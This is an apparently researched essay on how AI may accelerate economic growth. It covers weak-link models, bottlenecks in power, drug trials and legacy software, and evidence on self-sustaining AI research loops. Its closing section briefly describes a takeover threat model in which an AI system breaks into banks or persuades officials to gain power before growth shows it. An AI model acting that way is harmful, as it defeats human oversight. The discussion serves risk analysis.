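Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation contributed to past growth. They studied total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that remains after accounting for additional workers and capital. In US private business it grew by an average of 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They divide this growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × machine advantage).

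The baseline includes improvements from people getting better at their tasks and from other sources. The machine advantage is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline from output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income. This adjusted output grew by 2.3% a year. Automation contributed to that growth by letting the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which at σ = 0.3 explains 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points, of annual growth. Subtracting this from 2.3% leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year.

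Capital received 35% of income on average. For productivity to have grown by 1.2% a year when the baseline contributed almost nothing, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. People barely improved in seventy years beyond the gains from better education, which the data already account for. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a graduate today, without a computer, would not be much better at writing essays or inverting matrices than a graduate in 1950.

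These results rely on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks that need the most labour. If they do, the baseline is at most −0.1% and the machine advantage is at least 3.6 points.

In this account, automating a task does not immediately raise productivity, because a firm replaces a clerk with a machine when the two cost the same. The firm benefits later, as the machine improves each year and the clerk would not have. Productivity growth therefore depends on extending automation to new tasks.

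Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving at their historical rate. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, instead of reaching 42%, because machines would have become extremely productive at a fixed set of tasks that mattered less and less. Even though machines kept improving, productivity growth would have been 87% lower, a loss of about 1 percentage point a year.

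For their data on automated tasks, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks in each sector and estimate what fraction of each was automated in different decades. For private business, the average estimate rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. People then did only 19% of the tasks but still received 58% of the income, as a weak-link model would predict.

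Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their main result is sensitive to it. If the true rate of automation was half the rate they got from ChatGPT, the estimated machine advantage falls from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1, and the calculation no longer shows that automation was responsible for most of the growth. The result also depends on σ. Freezing automation removes at least 57% of productivity growth at σ = 0.1 and more than all of it at σ = 0.5. They had not yet repeated the queries to see how much the answers vary. The figures are still changing, and a summary of their February 2026 talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), put automation's contribution to past growth at about half.

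The general finding that growth came from using machines for more tasks is more believable than the exact figure of 87%. It also fits Hanson's conclusion, which he reached in a different way, that fast growth needs improvements across nearly the whole economy.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, which make machines better. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and funds more research. But new ideas become harder to find as ideas accumulate.

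In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. The other simulation assumes that machines everywhere outpace people by 9.5 points a year, as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

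Infinite income is a feature of the model's mathematics. Only human labour can be a weak link in this model, but Jones acknowledges that land and natural resources might be too. The fast simulation is also intentionally extreme. It begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual long-run rate, so the real economy was never on that path. Jones and Tonetti expect the future to combine elements of both simulations.

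A simple ratio shows why the two results differ so much:

Φ ≈ (growth in human productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output.

Φ measures how strongly automation and new ideas reinforce each other. If it is above 1, growth explodes even without a growing population. With human productivity growing by 0.5% a year and output by 3%, Φ is about 1 at the historical automation rate of 1.7% and about 2 at the computer industry's 4%. The full calculation for the historical case gives 0.95, so an automation rate slightly above ChatGPT's estimate would push Φ above 1, although the difference would take a very long time to show in growth figures.

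The long-run outcome also depends on whether people must always do some essential tasks. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the slow simulation, the economy follows nearly the same path in both cases for the next 75 years, so we could not tell from ordinary growth over the coming decades which case is correct.

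The forecasts have already changed. In slides for a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones showed growth reaching 13% in the fast case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the slides have this happening by 2040, and argues that even this is too slow because capable robots will arrive around 2030.

### From written code to software people use

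Software development offers a present-day test, because AI has sped up some of its stages much more than others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, using public records and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as a developer types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete tasks alone.

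They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer who had been equally active in the same week one year earlier. Choosing someone from the year before reduced the risk that the comparison group was quietly using AI as well. For developers who adopted all three kinds of tool, the combined effects were:

| Stage of development | Output relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
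| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, was up to 180% higher, but releases were only 30% higher. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a weak-link model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing code or planning a release. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

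The agreement is encouraging for the weak-link model, but these are different quantities, and human bottlenecks may not explain the whole decline. AI may write longer code to do the same job, which would raise the line count without adding work that reviewers could delay. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, so counting releases would understate the gain. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they were starting a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and by confirming that adopters and the developers they were matched with had followed similar trends before adoption.

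They also looked at whether people used the additional software, with data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, less so on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps did not gain even a modest audience.

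These stores do not include the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses, where much of the economic benefit might appear. Software is also where generative AI has advanced furthest, so the size of the effects may not carry over to other work. The new apps may lack users because they are worse or because people need time to discover them. Use should eventually catch up with supply if discovery is the bottleneck, but producing apps faster will not help if the extra ones are not worth using.

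## Which slow systems does everyone still depend on?

AI companies rely on power stations, factories and planning offices, which have not sped up along with the software. Everyone else relies on them too, and on hospitals, banks and benefit offices.

Whether AI could speed up one of these systems depends on why it is slow. Some delays are physical, such as waiting for concrete to set or a disease to progress. Others come from the law, or from how an organisation uses its staff and money. Some are deliberate protections, such as safety trials, which governments required after faster methods hurt people.

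### Electricity

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, used about 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, as Kitson (2026) reported in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. That is growth of about 16% a year, close to the 17% growth in 2025.

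According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and were likely to invest 75% more in 2026. Yet the agency's central projection for 2030 stayed close to the one it made in 2025, because bottlenecks mean companies can't quickly turn the extra money into working data centres.

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists six of these bottlenecks: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, computer memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a single unit. The memory shortage will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, faster than manufacturers can expand their factories. These delays are mostly physical, so AI can do little about them until it can help build factories.

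Much of the delay in connecting projects to the grid is organisational and legal. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a connection, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that up to 1,600 gigawatts could connect in the near term if grid companies used better equipment and regulators allowed more flexible connections. For example, a data centre might get its connection earlier if it agreed to use less power when demand is high.

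Some of the projects in these queues may never be built. After Ohio Power began requiring financial commitments from large customers, its list of proposed projects shrank from more than 30 gigawatts to 13, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Many developers had apparently reserved a place without being ready to pay for it. A shorter list should be easier to process, but BloombergNEF considers most such policies too new to show whether they speed up connections.

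*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grid can now support. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts the projected capacity of 93 large "AI factories" at around 50 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, they would use about 438 terawatt-hours, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. The IEA does not expect every planned project to go ahead.

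Some US developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas-fired power stations next to their data centres. About a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. But a site that must supply itself reliably needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. Turbines are also in short supply, so these developers may have to wait for them instead.

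AI can grow faster than its electricity supply. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, so a data centre can do far more work with the same power. But making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer. The grid therefore limits how widely companies can deploy the most demanding systems much more than it limits how capable those systems become.

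Data centres also affect the reliability of the grid they share with homes and hospitals. The UN's economic commission for Europe warned in September 2026 that in many regions companies were building data centres much faster than the grids to supply them, and that this could make electricity less reliable (Global Issues, *AI datacentres pose growing threat to electricity systems worldwide*, 2026). The power that AI servers draw can also swing repeatedly by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, and operators are installing batteries to smooth this out. AI can help the grid too, by spotting faults early and getting more use out of existing lines.

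### Local consent

A data centre also needs local approval. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

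These results do not measure national opinion, since such votes are held mainly where residents have already organised. AI cannot overcome a town's refusal with better designs. Developers can still build elsewhere, but if many towns refuse, the remaining sites may be further from spare grid capacity.

This slowness is partly legal and partly a deliberate protection for residents, who can vote on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks for them. Some of those drawbacks depend on policy. According to the IEA, a large, steady customer can lower electricity prices where the grid has spare capacity and raise them where the operator must build more. Residents may vote differently if they know that the developer will pay for the new lines.

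### A medicine that takes twelve years

A new medicine would still take years to reach patients even if AI made discovery instant. Suppose it needs four years of discovery, seven years of clinical trials and one year of review by a regulator. Instant discovery would cut the total from twelve years to eight. Making discovery a thousand times faster instead of ten times faster would save less than five additional months.

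These round numbers are close to real ones. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimated typical times for a large pharmaceutical company:

| Stage | Illustration | Paul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory testing | 4 years | 5.5 years |
| Clinical trials | 7 years | 6.5 years |
| Review and launch | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Total | 12 years | 13.5 years |

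Trials may take even longer. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) that medicines spent an average of 9.2 years in trials and 1.3 years in review. Preclinical work, including safety tests in animals, takes up one of the 5.5 years before trials, and a perfect design would not necessarily remove it.

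The Covid-19 vaccines came close to the case of instant discovery. Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of their vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. US authorisation came eleven months later, in December. So trials and manufacturing took up almost all the time, even in an emergency. (The quick design also relied on many years of earlier research.)

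But eleven months is far less than eight years, which suggests that much of the usual delay is organisational. Governments paid companies to start manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and researchers overlapped stages that normally follow one another. The vaccine trials also had a physical advantage that few others share, because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months to show the difference between vaccine and placebo. A trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia over ten years cannot finish that quickly unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

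### Do regulators matter more when ideas are cheap?

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that human bottlenecks become more important as AI becomes more productive. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for medicines, he writes, the rate of approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would limit progress, rather than the rate of discovery. This is the weak-link argument applied to one industry. Delay would also do more harm than before, because a year's wait for ten good medicines deprives ten groups of patients instead of one.

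However, the review itself is only a small part of the delay. The FDA aims to decide on a new drug within about a year of the application, or eight months for a priority case. Eliminating the review would save about one of the eight years that would remain even if discovery were instant. Cowen's argument is stronger if it includes the FDA's influence over trials, because the agency also decides what evidence a company must collect.

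AI might ease the bottleneck by proposing better drug candidates as well as more of them. The industry group's data show that about 8% of the drugs that enter trials reach the market. If AI doubled that share, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as before. The early evidence is mixed. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, but the sample was very small.

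One AI-designed drug has since produced encouraging results. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a twelve-week trial in which 71 patients with a serious lung disease received either a placebo or one of three regimens of the drug. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group. Insilico Medicine, the drug's developer, took only about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate molecule. It chose the molecule in early 2021, but these results appeared more than four years later, and the drug still needs larger and longer trials.

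Regulators have begun to speed up their own work. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa to help summarise documents and review trial plans. CNN reported the following month that some employees had seen it invent studies, so reviewers still had to check its answers. Also in June, the FDA announced a voucher scheme that aims to cut selected reviews to one or two months, partly by having specialists from different offices assess an application together. The time saved would come mostly from reorganising the work, which a regulator could have done without AI.

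Drug trials are slow partly because effects take time to appear and partly because the rules are designed to protect patients. Since 1962, US law has required companies to prove that a medicine works. Congress added this requirement after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. AI can help find suitable patients, prepare documents and identify drugs likely to fail. Shortening the observation period is riskier, because some side effects appear only after long use.

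### Old computers and the people who maintain them

Many governments and banks run essential services on software from the 1970s or earlier, often written in COBOL, a programming language designed in 1959. Universities rarely teach COBOL now, and many of the people who know it best have retired.

In April 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, more than 362,000 New Jersey residents applied for unemployment benefits within two weeks. The state paid these benefits through computer systems that were over 40 years old, and Governor Phil Murphy publicly asked for volunteers who could program in COBOL. Congress had also just extended benefits to new groups and added $600 a week, so states had to change their software when demand was greatest.

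The historian Mar Hicks (2020) argues in *Built to Last* that the old software kept working through the delays that followed. The website where people applied broke down, and it was written in Java, a much newer language. Old software has often been used and corrected for decades, so its age alone is a poor sign of weakness. The danger is that too few people understand it well enough to change it quickly. That is an organisational problem, since employers could have trained successors.

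Replacing an old system takes many people who are also needed for other work. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in a system about 60 years old, which it had planned to replace by 2030. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the IRS had paused essential parts of the replacement to move staff to more urgent tasks, and no longer had a completion date.

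AI could help more with old government software than with transformers or clinical trials, because it can read the code, explain it and translate it into a modern language. Confirming that the translation behaves like the original is harder. Decades of changes in the law may be recorded only in the code, so there may be no complete description to check the translation against. Engineers can run old tax returns or benefit claims through both systems and compare the results, which may take far less time than waiting for new ones. They would still have to investigate each difference, and some would turn out to be old mistakes that people had come to rely on. Most agencies would also want to run the two systems side by side for a while before switching the old one off, which would add time but protect the people waiting for their money.

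## How long could the gap last?

A partial takeoff can end in two ways. The slow sectors may speed up until the takeoff is full, or the fast technologies may run into difficulties that let the rest of the economy catch up. Forecasts of when the slow sectors might speed up differ by decades. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, income per person still grows only 2.5% a year in 2075. At least one of their critics expects robots to match human workers by about 2030.

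### Reasons to expect a short gap

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. Its basic parts would have been familiar to an economist ten years ago. Coey suggests several changes to the model, most of which would shorten the gap it predicts.

One change to the model would be to let innovation respond to bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves every task in a fixed pattern. Real companies choose what to work on, and they have the most to gain from easing the most expensive bottlenecks. The Baumol effect strengthens this incentive. As hospitals take up more of a country's spending, a machine that saves nurses' time becomes more valuable to its inventor.

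Money flows to bottlenecks, but removing them can take years, as the shortage of gas turbines shows. AI may also draw researchers away from the hardest problems, because it works best on subjects with plenty of data. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study of scientific papers published since 1980, which found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. One counterexample is that after AlphaFold2 began predicting the shapes of proteins, biologists did more work on proteins whose structure had been unknown.

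Coey also points out that the model cannot represent AI improving itself, because it does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas. Another suggestion is to treat AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment rather than population. That would ease the main constraint on growth in the model, the slow growth of human labour, but only for tasks that a digital worker can do, such as programming but not rewiring a house. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model around them.

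How long the gap lasts therefore depends a lot on robots. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects the economy to be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040, fast enough to double in less than three years. In Jones's fastest case it grows by 13% a year and doubles in a little under six. Jones expects people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia overnight or rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey expects that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

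McCluskey argues that AI changed about a decade ago, when researchers moved from systems built for a single task to systems that carry what they learn from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this change. McCluskey thinks robot software now mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Once robots can do the essential work, human labour is no longer the weak link, so the low value of σ matters much less.

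The least certain step is from software to physical work. McCluskey's main evidence is rapid progress on cognitive tasks, which he believes will extend to physical ones. Companies would also have to build a huge number of robots. Factories installed about 540,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The world has about 3.6 billion workers. If robots as capable as people arrived in 2030, with 540,000 made that year and production doubling every year after, there would be enough to do the work of a tenth of the workforce in 2039. If each robot ran day and night and did the work of three people, that would happen in 2037. Growth of 30% by 2040 is possible on these assumptions, but it would come much later if production doubled only every two years.

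*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also treats robots as decisive. It describes a surge in AI research, called an intelligence explosion, that first leads to better technology, including cheaper robots. An industrial explosion follows when robots can build factories that make more robots. On this account, a partial takeoff lasts from the start of the intelligence explosion until the industrial explosion begins.

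### How growth could explode despite bottlenecks

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one sector also help researchers in others. Automating research strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better technology makes research more productive, which leads to still better technology. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find.

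Suppose each time technology improves by 1%, finding the next 1% in the same time takes 1.5% more research effort. If the improvement adds 0.9% to research effort through better AI and 0.4% through higher output, the total is 1.3%, so progress gradually slows. If higher output adds 0.7% instead, the total is 1.6% and progress accelerates. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why modest automation outside software could matter. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

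World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a similar condition in terms of money. Growth becomes explosive if every dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

Bottlenecks do not prevent this explosion, Davidson and colleagues find, as long as machines take over tasks fast enough. The reason is that the ceiling on output rises as fewer tasks need people. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines are unlimited, and people can move freely to the tasks that still need them. If people must do 20% of tasks, output can reach 25 times what they could produce alone. If they must do only 10%, it can reach 100 times. Halving the human share of tasks therefore raises the ceiling fourfold, and the time this takes makes an enormous difference:

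| Time to halve the tasks that need people | Growth of the ceiling on output |
|---|---|
| 41 years | 3.4% a year |
| 10 years | 15% a year |
| 3 years | 59% a year |

The 41-year figure corresponds to Jones and Tonetti's estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Output may grow more slowly than its ceiling, because companies have to build the machines and workers have to retrain. But the table shows that people who agree about weak links can still expect very different futures, mainly because they disagree about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks.

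### Reasons to expect a long gap

Physical work could keep economic growth slow. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. He assumes that AI can do every valuable task if it has enough computing power. Under that assumption, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, and growth then depends on how fast computing power expands. But if people still had to do some physical bottleneck work, a shortage of workers such as builders or nurses would hold back output, however many chips companies added.

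AI's abilities may also stay uneven within office work and research. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner calls this "jaggedness" and suggests several reasons it might last. Developers can train AI intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. Nobody can check a business strategy that way, since its results may take years to appear.

Some work also depends on information that is hard to give to a computer. One of Toner's colleagues at a policy research centre at Georgetown University spends most of her time managing the centre's finances. She has to use several awkward computer systems, recognise which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception. Other settings are difficult because people will try to trick the AI, so an army or an online shop may not be able to use one that is easily fooled, although a scientist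 can.

Even research that looks cognitive can depend on physical experience. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his experiments, finds out why they don't work and rebuilds them. A former adviser could have helped him over a video call, but that advice would have drawn on decades in the laboratory. Some materials research already suits robots, though, because they can mix the ingredients and measure the result automatically.

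Toner argues that the order in which AI gains abilities matters, and that people may keep working alongside it for a long time to cover its weaknesses. She does not claim that AI will never overcome those weaknesses, or that progress will be uneventful. Some of her examples are out of date because they involve models from 2024 and 2025, but her reasons for the unevenness have held up better.

Organisations may be slow to adopt AI even where it works well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by human and organisational change. Kapoor and Narayanan earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Electricity took about forty years to make American factories much more productive.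 Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

AI could spread faster than electricity did because companies can use it through computers they already own. Competition could also speed adoption if new companies organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. But new companies cannot easily replace a court, a drug regulator or a power grid. Kapoor and colleagues argue that if clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine, the next step is to ask how to make testing faster. The length of the gap therefore depends partly on political decisions about whether to change such institutions.

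### How a takeoff in AI research could stall

The gap would also narrow if AI stopped pulling ahead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI. Such a loop does not always lead to an explosion. For example, better computer chips have long improved the tools for designing chips without making progress infinitely fast.

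*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Karthik Tadepalli, 2026) works out when the loop would sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In this model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given chip can do on those tasks. Both must improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

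If only efficiency improves quickly, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. AI that improves quickly only in capability can attempt nearly everything but has too little computing power to do it all. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for AI to do the work of another 4,000. Even if AI learns to do every task, the company's research capacity can't exceed that of 5,000 people. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows unless each chip can do more work.

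Tadepalli measures the two conditions as

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

capability return = rate at which human-only tasks shrink / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort).

Each return must be above 1 to keep the loop going. AI efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The formula uses continuous growth rates, which are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency return is 0.92 divided by 0.86, or 1.07. Doubling total research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain the loop needs.

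Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses time horizons to estimate the shrinking human share. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better algorithms rather than more computing power, and sets σ at 0.61. The capability return is then 3.45, well above 1.

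Because the data are poor, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs:

| Result | Share of calculations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so the loop sustains itself | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency has the lower of the two returns in 80% of the calculations. The efficiency return is also the less certain of the two, because published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

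Tadepalli's model leaves out researchers' need for chips to run experiments, and that need could make a stall more likely. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could slow the loop. A thousand AI researchers may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same experiment to finish. Other simplifications in Tadepalli's model could lead it to overstate the chance of a stall. It does not give special weight to AI that is far better than people at choosing research directions, and it never allows full automation. It also holds the number of chips fixed, whereas companies are adding them rapidly, which can keep progress fast even without a self-sustaining loop.

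Rapid progress in AI research would also not carry over fully to other fields. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory with a fixed budget. If machines account for 20% of its research spending, making them 1% better speeds up its progress by about 0.2%. Taking over new tasks eventually matters much more than getting better at the old ones. With σ at 0.5 in the same model, AI that was infinitely good at half the tasks in a field where people had done all the work would make progress four times as fast. If it was infinitely good at 90% of the tasks, progress would be a hundred times as fast.

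### The evidence in late 2026

AI is improving very quickly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, their November update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them involving software. If the trend continued, a little under two years from now they would complete tasks that take a person a working year.

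The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could make the trend wrong too.

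Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, more than double the previous record. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks long enough to test the model properly.

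A faster doubling time makes a self-sustaining loop only slightly more likely in Tadepalli's model. Replacing Tadepalli's 4.3-month doubling time with METR's 3.6 months raises the capability return from 3.45 to about 4.1, but 3.45 was already high enough for such a loop. The efficiency return stays at 1.07, so better data on efficiency would do far more to settle whether the loop can sustain itself.

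Unevenness can also disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests players in unfamiliar, game-like environments where they must work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). This is strong evidence against treating any particular weakness as permanent. But a computer can score a game automatically, so the result fits Toner's view that AI improves fastest where checking is easy.

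Progress is less clear where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Work that depends on judgement is a large part of research, so these failures suggest that people will remain a bottleneck in AI development for now. However, METR found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

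Reports from inside AI companies differ on how much AI is speeding up its own development. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The new model scored above the lab's usual trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

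The October report and Kavukcuoglu's remark can both be true. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, such help could be essential and still only keep progress at its usual pace. The lab may also have sped up between October and late November. The October report deserves more weight because it compares progress with a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure.

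The effect may be larger at Anthropic. Newsroom America reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that the loop can sustain itself, because progress could settle at the new pace.

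### Danger before growth

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that AI could become dangerous before it has much effect on GDP. He thought the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce the risks from AI can no longer do much about them, matters most for safety, and that it could come before economic growth speeds up.

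GDP measures the market value of what an economy produces, so it is a poor guide to what an AI system could do to that economy. A system able to break into banks or persuade officials could gain great power without producing much that anyone buys. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so an AI project that earned $100 billion would add less than 0.1% to it. Statistical agencies also publish their first GDP estimates weeks after a quarter ends and may revise them for years, while METR's time horizons double in less than four months.

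Slow sectors make GDP an even later signal of AI progress. The economist Eli Dourado argues that AI will do little for housing, energy, transport and health, because the main obstacles there are regulatory and political. He expects far more change in media, but estimates that it makes up only about 2% of world output. Some readers conclude from this that AI may not transform the economy until it is capable of taking over the world. Others reply that obstacles to economic use do not make AI's capabilities jump suddenly. Capabilities could improve gradually for years while their economic effects stayed small, and people watching only the economy would still be surprised.

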